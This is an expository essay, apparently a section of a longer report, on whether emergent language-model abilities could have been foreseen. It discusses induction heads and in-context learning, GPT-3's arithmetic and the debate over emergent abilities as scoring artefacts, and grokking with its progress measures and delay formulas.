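3. The same head copies "Okoro" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain why this takes two layers. The positions of "Okoro" and the second "Zeb" share no information at the start, so the second head has nothing to match until the first head has run. The rule works for names the model has never seen because it depends on the earlier text in the prompt, not on facts stored in the parameters. Researchers test for it by giving a model a random string of tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each head attends, during the repeat, to the token it should copy.

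A list of worked examples resembles this test. If the prompt pairs several items with labels and then repeats one of the items, an induction head can supply its label. But most few-shot tasks ask about an item that is not on the list, so copying alone can't solve them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined induction heads by the narrow copying behaviour, then tried to show that they also play a major role in in-context learning generally.

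The Anthropic team measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th, which shows how much the model benefits from more context. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly, the loss curve showed a visible bump, and induction heads formed, all in the same short period. Models with only one layer, which can't form the heads in this way, showed no such change. When the researchers switched off the induction heads in small models made only of attention layers, most of the in-context learning disappeared. For larger models with other components, their evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) calls for more experiments that switch off heads before anyone extends the theory beyond models with two attention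 layers.

### Which heads do the few-shot work

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran such experiments in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, and their results weaken the case for induction heads. (Steinhardt also made the argument from past surprises.) They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, for example "give the opposite of this word". If researchers insert that output while the model processes a prompt without examples, the model tends to do the task anyway.

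When Yin and Steinhardt disabled function vector heads, few-shot performance dropped much further than when they disabled induction heads, especially in the larger models. The two mechanisms are distinct but related, since many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training. The dispute is partly about definitions. The Anthropic team measured how much a long preceding text helps a model predict what comes next, and copying names and phrases from that text helps a great deal. GPT-3 surprised people with its few-shot accuracy on tasks, which is a different quantity.

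*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes another experiment that bears on the abruptness, which involved training models while ignoring the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. The sudden changes of ordinary training did not appear. Prefix matching became weaker but survived, perhaps because information about the previous token is useful for other purposes, such as reassembling a word split into several tokens. So the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw depends on how much training rewards copying, which developers can measure in their training text before they start.

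### Which data favour it, and when it fades

Chan and colleagues studied the influence of data more directly in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained transformers on sequences of labelled pictures, in which a network could either memorise the label of each class or read it off earlier in the sequence. Networks were more likely to read the sequence when items of one class appeared in clusters, when items within a class varied widely, and when labels changed their meaning from one sequence to another. Ordinary text has similar features. A character's name may occur two hundred times in one novel and never in the next, and the word "bank" means different things in different documents.

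These features also made the networks worse at memorising. Networks both memorised and learned from context well only when a few classes were very common and most were rare, as with words in a language. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn from context at all. The work suggests that a forecaster in 2020 could have learned something about in-context learning from the statistics of the training text and the choice of a transformer. But it came two years after GPT-3, and its experiments used pictures, which are very different from tasks like translating Romanian.

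In-context learning can also disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues trained small transformers for much longer on similar data. The networks first learned to use the examples in the sequence, then came to rely on memorised labels instead, while their training loss kept falling. A penalty on large parameters made the ability last longer. Language models may be less prone to this, since ordinary text keeps presenting names and facts that no model has memorised. Even so, correctly forecasting that an ability will appear doesn't establish that it will last until training ends, and the loss doesn't show that it is disappearing.

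### A law for when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether anyone could say before training when induction heads will form. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text each, and added six public models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula to the 35 models in which the heads had formed:

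N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens after which the heads start to form, B is the batch size (the number of text passages used for each parameter update), and C is the context size (the number of tokens in each passage). For B = 16 and C = 1,024, N is e^13.26 × 16^0.63 × 1,024^0.38, or about 46 million tokens. Three training runs with these settings, differing only in their random seed, formed the heads after about 53 million tokens on average. For the Pythia models, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 820 million.

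The formula leaves out model size because it made no detectable difference. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at r = .986, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the same models were used to fit the formula and both counts contain the product of B and C. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of parameter adjustments needed by the other seven. Over five such splits, it still explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. The evidence on size is weaker than it appears. The models ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is a little over two orders of magnitude rather than the three the team reports, and every model above 350 million parameters had the same batch and context size.

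The formula predicts when the heads form, assuming they do. To find out what determines whether they form, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurs and how reliably it is followed by the same token as before. When the combination of the two was too low, the heads never formed, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. In ordinary text, passages of 16 tokens or fewer contained too few repeats for heads to form.

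Muşat and colleagues derived a different result for a simplified network with two attention layers. They proved that training changes only 19 independent quantities in it, however large it is, and found in experiments that three of these make up the induction head. The three always emerge in the same order, and the time they need grows with the square of the context length. In the formula, however, a longer context means fewer parameter updates before the heads form. The difference is probably due to the training set-ups. In the simplified network, only one answer at the end of each sequence counts towards the loss, so a longer sequence only adds places to search. In ordinary training, a longer passage also supplies more tokens and repeats to learn from.

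### From induction heads to few-shot skill

The formula predicts how a model will score on repeated random tokens, but GPT-3's results show that this score is a poor guide to few-shot skill. OpenAI trained the smallest of its eight models on batches of about half a million tokens and the largest on batches of 3.2 million. If the formula extends that far, which nobody has tested, the smallest model formed induction heads after roughly 330 million tokens and the largest after about 1.1 billion, both less than half a per cent of the 300 billion tokens that each model trained on. All eight models should therefore have had induction heads almost from the start. Yet the smallest scored 1.3 on translating Romanian to English, and examples in the prompt made it worse at LAMBADA, while the largest gained 27 points from them on WebQuestions.

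Few-shot skill grew with model size, but the formation of induction heads did not depend on size. Forecasters need a law like the one for induction heads that covers function vector heads, or whatever else lets a model infer the task from the prompt. They also need a way to predict few-shot scores from the presence of such heads.

### Foreseen in outline, unpredicted in detail

OpenAI foresaw that larger models would get more out of prompts. It had the GPT-2 curves, wrote down the hypothesis and used a great deal of computing power to test it. Much of the field either ignored the same curves or, like Bisk and colleagues, drew the opposite conclusion. So on the broadest question, whether something of this kind would appear, some people foresaw it and many others ignored it, although the clearest statement of the hypothesis came out on the same day as the results.

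I have found no published forecast of GPT-3's few-shot score on any task.

On some tasks, though, a simple extrapolation would have come close. A straight line through the WebQuestions scores at 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, with size on a logarithmic axis, gives 49 per cent at 175 billion. GPT-3 scored 41.5. The same method gives 34 per cent on Natural Questions, a similar test, where GPT-3 scored 30. The results on such tasks were unpredicted, but a well-funded laboratory could have roughly predicted them before GPT-3 existed, since Google had already trained a model with 11 billion parameters in 2019.

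There was no such warning on other tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the six smallest models scored between 47 and 56 per cent with examples, about the same as guessing. The 13-billion model scored 61 and GPT-3 scored 73. A forecaster with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters would have had no trend to extend, and nobody in 2020 had a method for looking inside the network instead. The improvement on RTE can fairly be called unpredictable with the tools of the time, at least for someone who had only test scores.

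Even well-informed readers failed to foresee the practical consequences. Nostalgebraist, who found the scores unsurprising, doubted that few-shot prompting would be very useful and expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning. Today, most people who give a language model a new task simply write a prompt.

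## Did GPT-3's arithmetic appear suddenly, or did the score hide gradual progress?

Writers cite GPT-3's arithmetic more often than any other past surprise. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could add three-digit numbers, a task that smaller versions of the same model almost always got wrong. Since 2023 a group at Stanford has argued that jumps like this one come mostly from how researchers score the answers.

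### Ten kinds of sum

Brown and colleagues tested the eight models of the GPT-3 series on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. A prompt contained 50 solved examples and then a question such as "What is 556 plus 497?" An answer counted only if the model wrote exactly the right number. These are the percentages for three of the ten:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
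|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

In three-digit addition, the smallest model got 3 of the 2,000 problems right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, 54 times larger, got 18. The 13-billion-parameter model got 168, and GPT-3 got about 1,600. Ganguli and colleagues compared the graph of these scores to a hockey stick. OpenAI trained no model between those last two in size, so nobody knows where in that thirteenfold gap most of the rise happened.

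Accuracy jumped at a different model size for each task. Two-digit addition improved sharply between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while four- and five-digit addition had only begun to improve at 175 billion, where GPT-3 got 25.5 per cent and 9.3 per cent of problems right. It did better on three-digit subtraction (94.2 per cent) than on three-digit addition, perhaps because the difference between two three-digit numbers never has four digits. It scored only 21.3 per cent on problems like 6 + (4 × 8).

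How steep the leap looks also depends on the prompt. GPT-3 got 34.2 per cent of three-digit additions right with no examples and 65.5 per cent with one. More examples did not always help. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73 per cent with one example and 55.5 per cent with fifty.

A model could also score well by remembering sums from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. The training text still mattered indirectly. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites evidence that models do much better on arithmetic problems whose numbers appear often in their training text.

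### Why arithmetic became the stock example

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and its first example is arithmetic. On a graph, scores for such an ability stay close to the level of guessing up to some scale, then rise well above it.

Arithmetic fits this definition unusually well. Lucky guesses at a four-digit number are so rare that they barely affect the flat part of the curve. Researchers can also generate as many new problems as they like, and nobody disputes the answers.

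Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. The threshold also differs between families of models. On a BIG-Bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models first score above chance at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models do so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues accept that an ability's threshold is not fixed and that better training data could lower it.

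Another of their examples shows that a flat curve can mislead even a model's developers. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, and it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

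Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own examples, that marking long answers as simply right or wrong may disguise many small improvements as one large one. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores had not moved. But they considered the scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where a model has no long answer to get partly right.

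### How a score can turn gradual progress into a leap

The objection became an argument in its own right when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how it could work mathematically. Suppose that a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and that an error in one digit makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting all k digits right is then:

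P(whole answer right) = p^k

About half of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 have four digits, and nearly all the others have three. With k = 4, a score of 1 per cent corresponds to an accuracy on each digit, p, of about 0.32, a score of 8 per cent to 0.53, and a score of 80 per cent to 0.95. The score rises eightyfold while p roughly triples. These numbers are only an illustration, because they assume that the digits are independent, and in practice a forgotten carry also makes the next digit wrong.

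Schaeffer and colleagues work with tokens instead of digits, and connect p to the scaling law. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of p, so if that loss is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α). Both loss and p change smoothly with size, but the score, p^k, stays near zero for most of the range and then climbs steeply. They concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but say that the curves still look like the published ones.

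Multiple-choice tests have no long answers, but their scores can also jump while the model improves gradually. A question usually scores 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the strongest wrong option stays at 30 per cent while that of the right option rises gradually from 28 to 32 per cent, the score goes from 0 to 1. This explains jumps on multiple-choice tests, which Wei and colleagues thought partial credit could not explain.

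Small tests can make a jump in scores look even sharper. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so its slight ability goes undetected.

### Four tests of the idea

Schaeffer and colleagues first had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact scoring, which accepts only fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The second measure was token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. If the right answer is 10540 and each digit is a token, 10440 is wrong under exact scoring but only one replacement away from correct. By this measure,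 performance improved steadily with size.

Four models are very few for judging smoothness, however. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, a wider gap than in OpenAI's original data, and performance could have either risen smoothly or jumped between them.

The second test kept exact scoring but used many more questions. Every model, even the smallest, now did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^k predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability that earlier tests were too small to detect.

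The researchers' third test covered many more tasks, taken from BIG-Bench. Over 92 per cent of the jumps that people had identified there occurred under just two scores, exact match and the multiple-choice score described above. This share is weaker evidence that the scores produced the jumps if most BIG-Bench results use those two scores anyway. As a more direct check, the researchers rescored LaMDA's published answers. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice score, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

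Finally, they deliberately produced leaps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. Larger versions of a network that compressed and reconstructed small photographs made steadily smaller errors. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of score can make gradual improvement look like a leap, but they don't show that it caused any particular leap in a language model.

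The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some earlier claims of them appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less guarded in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Why critics were not satisfied

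Wei replied that for many tasks people want the exact answer, such as 38 for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the same point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete in training jumps a little higher every week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. That sharp rise is also real if the athlete has to clear the hurdle. Barak adds that many real tasks, particularly those involving reasoning, require every step to be right. Under the same independence assumption, a model that gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time solves about 11 per cent of problems, and one that gets each step right 99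 per cent of the time solves about 90 per cent.

Barak's comparison supports the Stanford group's mathematics but changes the conclusion to draw from it. When exact scoring is the natural measure of a useful or dangerous ability, as it can be, people will experience a sudden change even though something underneath changed smoothly.

People who worry about surprises mostly want to know whether they could have used the smooth quantity to predict them. Before the mirage paper came out, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows the scaling of language models, complained that forecasters could extend the line for overall loss but could not say which ability would come next, or at what loss a model would start to learn from examples or be able to hack a computer. Barak agrees that someone could predict a model's loss exactly without knowing which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with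 a tenth of the compute already solves.

Wei accepts that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if people could use it to predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He also argues that smooth substitutes do not always exist. When models transcribe words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and on some tasks scores that give partial credit rise at the same point as the exact score.

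Schaeffer and colleagues chose their substitute scores after seeing the leaps, and with enough freedom to choose, someone can nearly always find a score that makes an old curve look smooth. Edit distance isn't an especially contrived choice, since teachers also give marks for nearly correct sums. But it is much easier to find a score that smooths a known curve than one that forecasts a new model's result.

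### Would digit accuracy have forecast GPT-3?

The p^k illustration allows a rough attempt at a forecast from OpenAI's published scores. Taking the fourth root of each model's score in three-digit addition gives an implied digit accuracy p, and −ln p is the implied loss per digit. For the 13-billion model, a score of 8.4 per cent gives a p of 0.54 and a loss of 0.62. A power law fitted to these losses for the smaller models can then be extended to 175 billion parameters and converted back into a score:

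| Models used to fit the power law | Forecast score at 175 billion |
|---|---|
| The six models up to 6.7 billion | 3% |
| All seven models up to 13 billion | 10% |
| Only the 6.7- and 13-billion models | 82% |
| *Actual score* | *80%* |

The last forecast is almost exactly right, but a forecaster in early 2020 would have had little reason to trust two points over seven. The first forecast might have seemed more trustworthy, because its exponent of about 0.08 nearly matches that of the scaling law for overall loss. It would have led the forecaster to expect GPT-3 to fail at three-digit addition.

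The implied digit accuracy also rises unevenly, from 0.20 to 0.31 as the models grow 54-fold, and then to 0.54 when their size only doubles. This may be because the formula, p^k, wrongly assumes that the model gets each digit right or wrong independently. A model that learns to carry will start to get several digits right together. The formula also fails across problem lengths. A model that got 95 per cent of digits right would get about 77 per cent of five-digit answers right, yet GPT-3 got only 25.5 per cent of four-digit additions right, and their answers have four or five digits. Each digit is harder to get right in a longer sum. *Language Model Behavior* explains that this may be partly because models split large numbers into tokens unpredictably.

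The probabilities the models gave to answers would have been a better basis for a forecast, and OpenAI had them. An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), published five months after GPT-3, shows the loss on correct answers to arithmetic questions improving smoothly with model size. The paper nevertheless describes qualitative "phases of learning", most clearly in two questions about the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave no significant probability to the correct answers. Larger ones recognized that the question was about a president but put most of their probability on George Washington both times, and only the largest got both right.

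OpenAI could have made such a graph for the models up to 13 billion parameters before it finished GPT-3. The graph would have shown that arithmetic was improving, which the smallest models' exact scores hid. It might not have given a usable forecast, because someone would still have had to convert the loss into a score. Researchers have since developed methods for forecasting such thresholds from smaller models.

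### Writing out the steps

A model's performance can also jump because people change how they use it, as in the 2026 International AI Safety Report's example of adding large numbers step by step.

Working in steps helps because models write numbers from left to right, while carries move from right to left. In 4,827 + 3,175 = 8,002, the first digit is 8 rather than 7 because of a carry that starts in the last column. A model that answers immediately must work out all the carries internally before writing its first digit. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many successive steps may need a network whose number of layers grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. A model that first writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1" and continues column by column has only one easy step to do at a time. If it gets each of the four columns right 99 per cent of the time, it gets the whole sum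 right about 96 per cent of the time.

Having a model write out its steps also helped only above a certain model size. In work that Wei and colleagues describe, researchers trained LaMDA models further to write their intermediate results in a "scratchpad" when adding eight-digit numbers, and this helped only models with at least 40 million parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include their reasoning, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only when LaMDA had at least 68 billion parameters. In smaller models it didn't help or made results worse.

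The size at which a model can add depends partly on whether anyone has found a better prompt. Forecasters could not have used a curve of GPT-3's direct answers to five-digit sums, however smooth, to predict how well the same model would do when prompted to write out its working. To predict that, they would have had to think of the new prompt and test it on existing models.

### How models add internally

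Researchers have also looked inside models to see how they add, which might one day reveal an ability forming before it appears in the scores. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that did it well to have learned general rules, but they found that this one had not. If a model has no general rule, its success with short numbers is weak evidence of how it will do with longer ones.

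*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with three-digit addition. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the first digit of the answer the model was going to give. Linear probes, the simplest kind, recovered almost nothing at any layer. Elsewhere in the experiment, accuracy improved from layer to layer, which fits earlier evidence that a model's final layers compute the result. The researchers then tested whether probes could also recover the correct answer and so detect upcoming mistakes. Such a probe could be useful to forecasters if it found the correct answer inside a model that still wrote the wrong one. But the researchers studied finished models, and their results do not show whether a probe on a small model could forecast what a larger one will do.

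### The verdict on arithmetic

GPT-3's arithmetic was a real leap in usefulness, since a model that adds correctly 80% of the time can be used for things that a model with 1% accuracy cannot. But some of the underlying improvement was probably gradual, because smaller models had traces of the ability and the loss on correct answers improved smoothly. The mirage argument therefore weakens the claim that arithmetic appeared without precursors, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted when models would learn it.

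Nobody seems to have published a forecast that a model of GPT-3's size would add three-digit numbers. It was still predictable that arithmetic would improve, since the rise in two-digit addition scores from 12 to 55 per cent between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters was a strong hint. The size at which three-digit addition would become reliable was much harder to forecast, and the simple extrapolations above miss by a wide margin or succeed only with hindsight. OpenAI could have narrowed the uncertainty by first training a model of about 40 billion parameters, which would have cost far less than GPT-3, so the case doesn't support the claim that the leap was unpredictable in principle.

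## Could grokking have been foreseen?

Grokking happens while one small network is being trained, and the network's size never changes, so training a few more sizes of model, as OpenAI could have done for arithmetic, doesn't help to foresee it. For most of the run, the usual scores show no sign that the network will ever succeed on unseen data. This makes grokking a hard case for anyone who thinks that changes only look sudden. It is easy to study, though, because a whole run can take a few minutes on one graphics card.

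### What Power and colleagues saw

In *Grokking* (2022, first presented in 2021), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. One table listed every division modulo 97, about 9,300 entries in all. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The researchers trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the pattern of the entries.

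In the run that Steinhardt cites, the network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and it mastered the unseen entries only around step 1,000,000, after about a thousand times as many steps as it needed for the training entries. The loss on unseen entries was even more misleading than the accuracy, because it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Many practitioners stop a run when that loss starts to rise, and anyone who did so here would have stopped before the network succeeded.

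The length of the delay depended heavily on the set-up. With plenty of training entries, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together. Long delays were typical when the network had barely enough entries to generalise at all. In a table that combined rearrangements of five objects, cutting the training data by 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times longer. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to generalise even with 95 per cent of the table as training data. The researchers also chose settings for the million-step run to show how late generalisation can come. Their usual runs stopped after 100,000 steps and used a technique called weight decay, which this run did without.

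Nobody seems to have forecast grokking in transformers. Around 1990, physicists had predicted sudden generalisation in much simpler networks, and researchers had already described double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again. But according to Power and colleagues, practitioners expected only small improvements in accuracy once the test loss had stopped falling.

### What weight decay does

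Weight decay multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and λ is the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues usually set η to 0.001 and λ to 1, so decay shrank every parameter by 0.1 per cent per step. At that rate, a parameter halves in about 700 steps if nothing pushes it back up.

Early in training, the loss affects the parameters much more than weight decay does. Once a network has memorised its training data, the loss is almost zero and has little effect, but the decay continues. Many parameter settings fit the same training data, and weight decay moves the network towards those with smaller parameters. Of the adjustments that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data the network needed to generalise compared with most of the others.

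### How a small transformer adds

A year after his blog post, Steinhardt co-wrote the paper that did most to explain grokking, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 steps.

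The researchers then worked out from the finished network's parameters how it did the sums. Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. To add a and b, turn the hand by a hours and then by b hours, and read off where it points. The sine and cosine of an angle give the hand's position, so the network can do this with waves:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, says how many times the hand goes round the face as a runs from 0 to 113.
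2. It multiplies and combines these to get the position after both turns, using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the results and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

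A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. At a frequency of 14, the right answer scores 1, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 25 scores about 1.4 and 18 scores about −2.0.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously damaged its performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest was noise from another source. Power and colleagues had already seen a trace of such an algorithm in their plots of a network that had learned modular addition, which showed the numbers arranged in a circle.

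### Progress that the scores hide

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could check saved copies of the network from earlier in training to see how much of it the network had already learned. They built two progress measures, which change steadily before test accuracy improves. The restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the five key frequencies in its output are kept. The excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs when only those five are removed. Removing them makes little difference to a network that has only memorised its pairs, because it spreads its answers over all the frequencies, but a network that uses the algorithm depends on them completely.

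The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

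During circuit formation, training and test loss stay flat for 8,000 steps while the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the algorithm. By the end of this phase the algorithm works, but the memorised material still interferes with answers to unseen pairs. Weight decay then removes that material because the algorithm gives the same answers with smaller parameters, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises suddenly as the interference disappears.

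This is good evidence that grokking is gradual underneath, but it would not have helped anyone forecast the first case. Computing the restricted loss at step 3,000 requires knowing which five frequencies the network will be using at step 14,000, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. Another network might use different frequencies. Finding the algorithm took a lot of manual work on one tiny task. The researchers also say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen.

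They tracked two other quantities that need less hindsight. One is how strongly the network's parameters concentrate on a few frequencies, which can be measured by knowing that frequencies matter but not which ones. It rose sharply only during clean-up, too late to give much warning. The other is the sum of the squared parameters, which anyone can compute for any network without understanding it. It fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, and formulas published in 2026 use it to forecast the delay.

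Some months before Nanda's paper, Boaz Barak, who made the hurdle comparison about emergent abilities, found hidden progress in a different puzzle with Edelman and other colleagues. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), they trained networks to say whether the number of 1s in a few secret positions of a string of 0s and 1s was odd. With 20 positions and three secret ones, there are 1,140 possible trios. Knowing two of the three gives no advantage over guessing, so accuracy stays at 50 per cent and then leaps. The researchers proved that training gradually strengthens the parameters attached to the right positions long before this affects the loss, even though the network appears to search blindly until it gets lucky.

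This result is stronger evidence than Nanda's that grokking could have been foreseen, because Barak and colleagues derived the hidden progress from the mathematics of training instead of finding it in a finished network. But they could do so only because the puzzle is simple enough for someone to write down its solution exactly, which nobody can do for an ability such as writing working software.

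### Theories that predicted new behaviour

A theory built to explain a known surprise becomes more convincing if it also predicts something nobody has seen. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed such a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They treat the network as containing two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay eventually favours it.

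A memorising circuit works like a lookup table, so it needs larger weights for every additional training example, whereas the clock algorithm needs the same weights for 3,000 pairs as for 6,000. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and below it weight decay should favour memorising. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a grokked network would lose its ability on unseen data if its training continued on fewer examples than the critical number, which they call ungrokking. They also predicted that a new network trained on about the critical number might improve late but only part of the way, which they call semi-grokking. They ran both experiments and saw both effects.

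The theory predicted new behaviour and the condition that would produce it. It predicted what would happen with a given amount of data, but not at which training step. Ungrokking also matters to anyone who tests a model only once, because an ability can disappear if training continues under different conditions, much as in-context learning faded in Singh's experiments.

In *Predicting grokking long before it happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast whether individual runs would grok. The loss of networks that grokked much later tended to oscillate slowly early in training. The researchers split the early loss curve into waves of different speeds and used the strength of the slow ones to estimate whether grokking was likely, without finishing the run. The method doesn't predict how long the delay will be.

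### A formula for the delay

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the grokking delay, defined as the number of steps between 99 per cent accuracy on the training data and 99 per cent on unseen data. Its formula uses V, the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters. If only weight decay changed the parameters after memorisation, each step would multiply every parameter by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, and so multiply V by about 1 − 2ηλ. After t steps, V would have fallen from V_mem, its value at memorisation, to about V_mem × e^(−2ηλt).

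The researchers found that networks of one type tend to start succeeding on unseen data when V falls to a threshold, V_star. The delay is the time V takes to get there. In practice V falls more slowly than this calculation suggests, because AdamW, the method the researchers used to adjust the parameters, goes on making changes of its own that partly offset the decay. A measured correction, κ, allows for this. It was about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer, so V fell at about a quarter of the expected speed. The result is:

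delay = ln(V_mem / V_star) / (2 × κ × η × λ)

The group obtained both constants from ten runs of addition and multiplication modulo 97, with η at 0.001 and λ at 1. They found κ = 0.252 and V_star = 2,501. For a one-layer transformer at this setting, V_mem is about 11,800:

1. The ratio V_mem / V_star is 11,800 / 2,501, or about 4.72, and its natural logarithm is 1.55.
2. The denominator is 2 × 0.252 × 0.001 × 1, or 0.000504.
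3. The delay is 1.55 / 0.000504, or about 3,080 steps.

In the group's runs at this setting, networks memorised the training data at about step 200 and grokked at about step 3,000, a delay of 2,800 steps. The forecast delay is 10 per cent too long, but this does not really test the forecast, because its constants came from the same setting. A fairer test is to cut the learning rate to a tenth, which should make the delay ten times longer, about 30,800 steps, if V_mem stays the same. Three networks trained that way grokked at a median of step 35,600.

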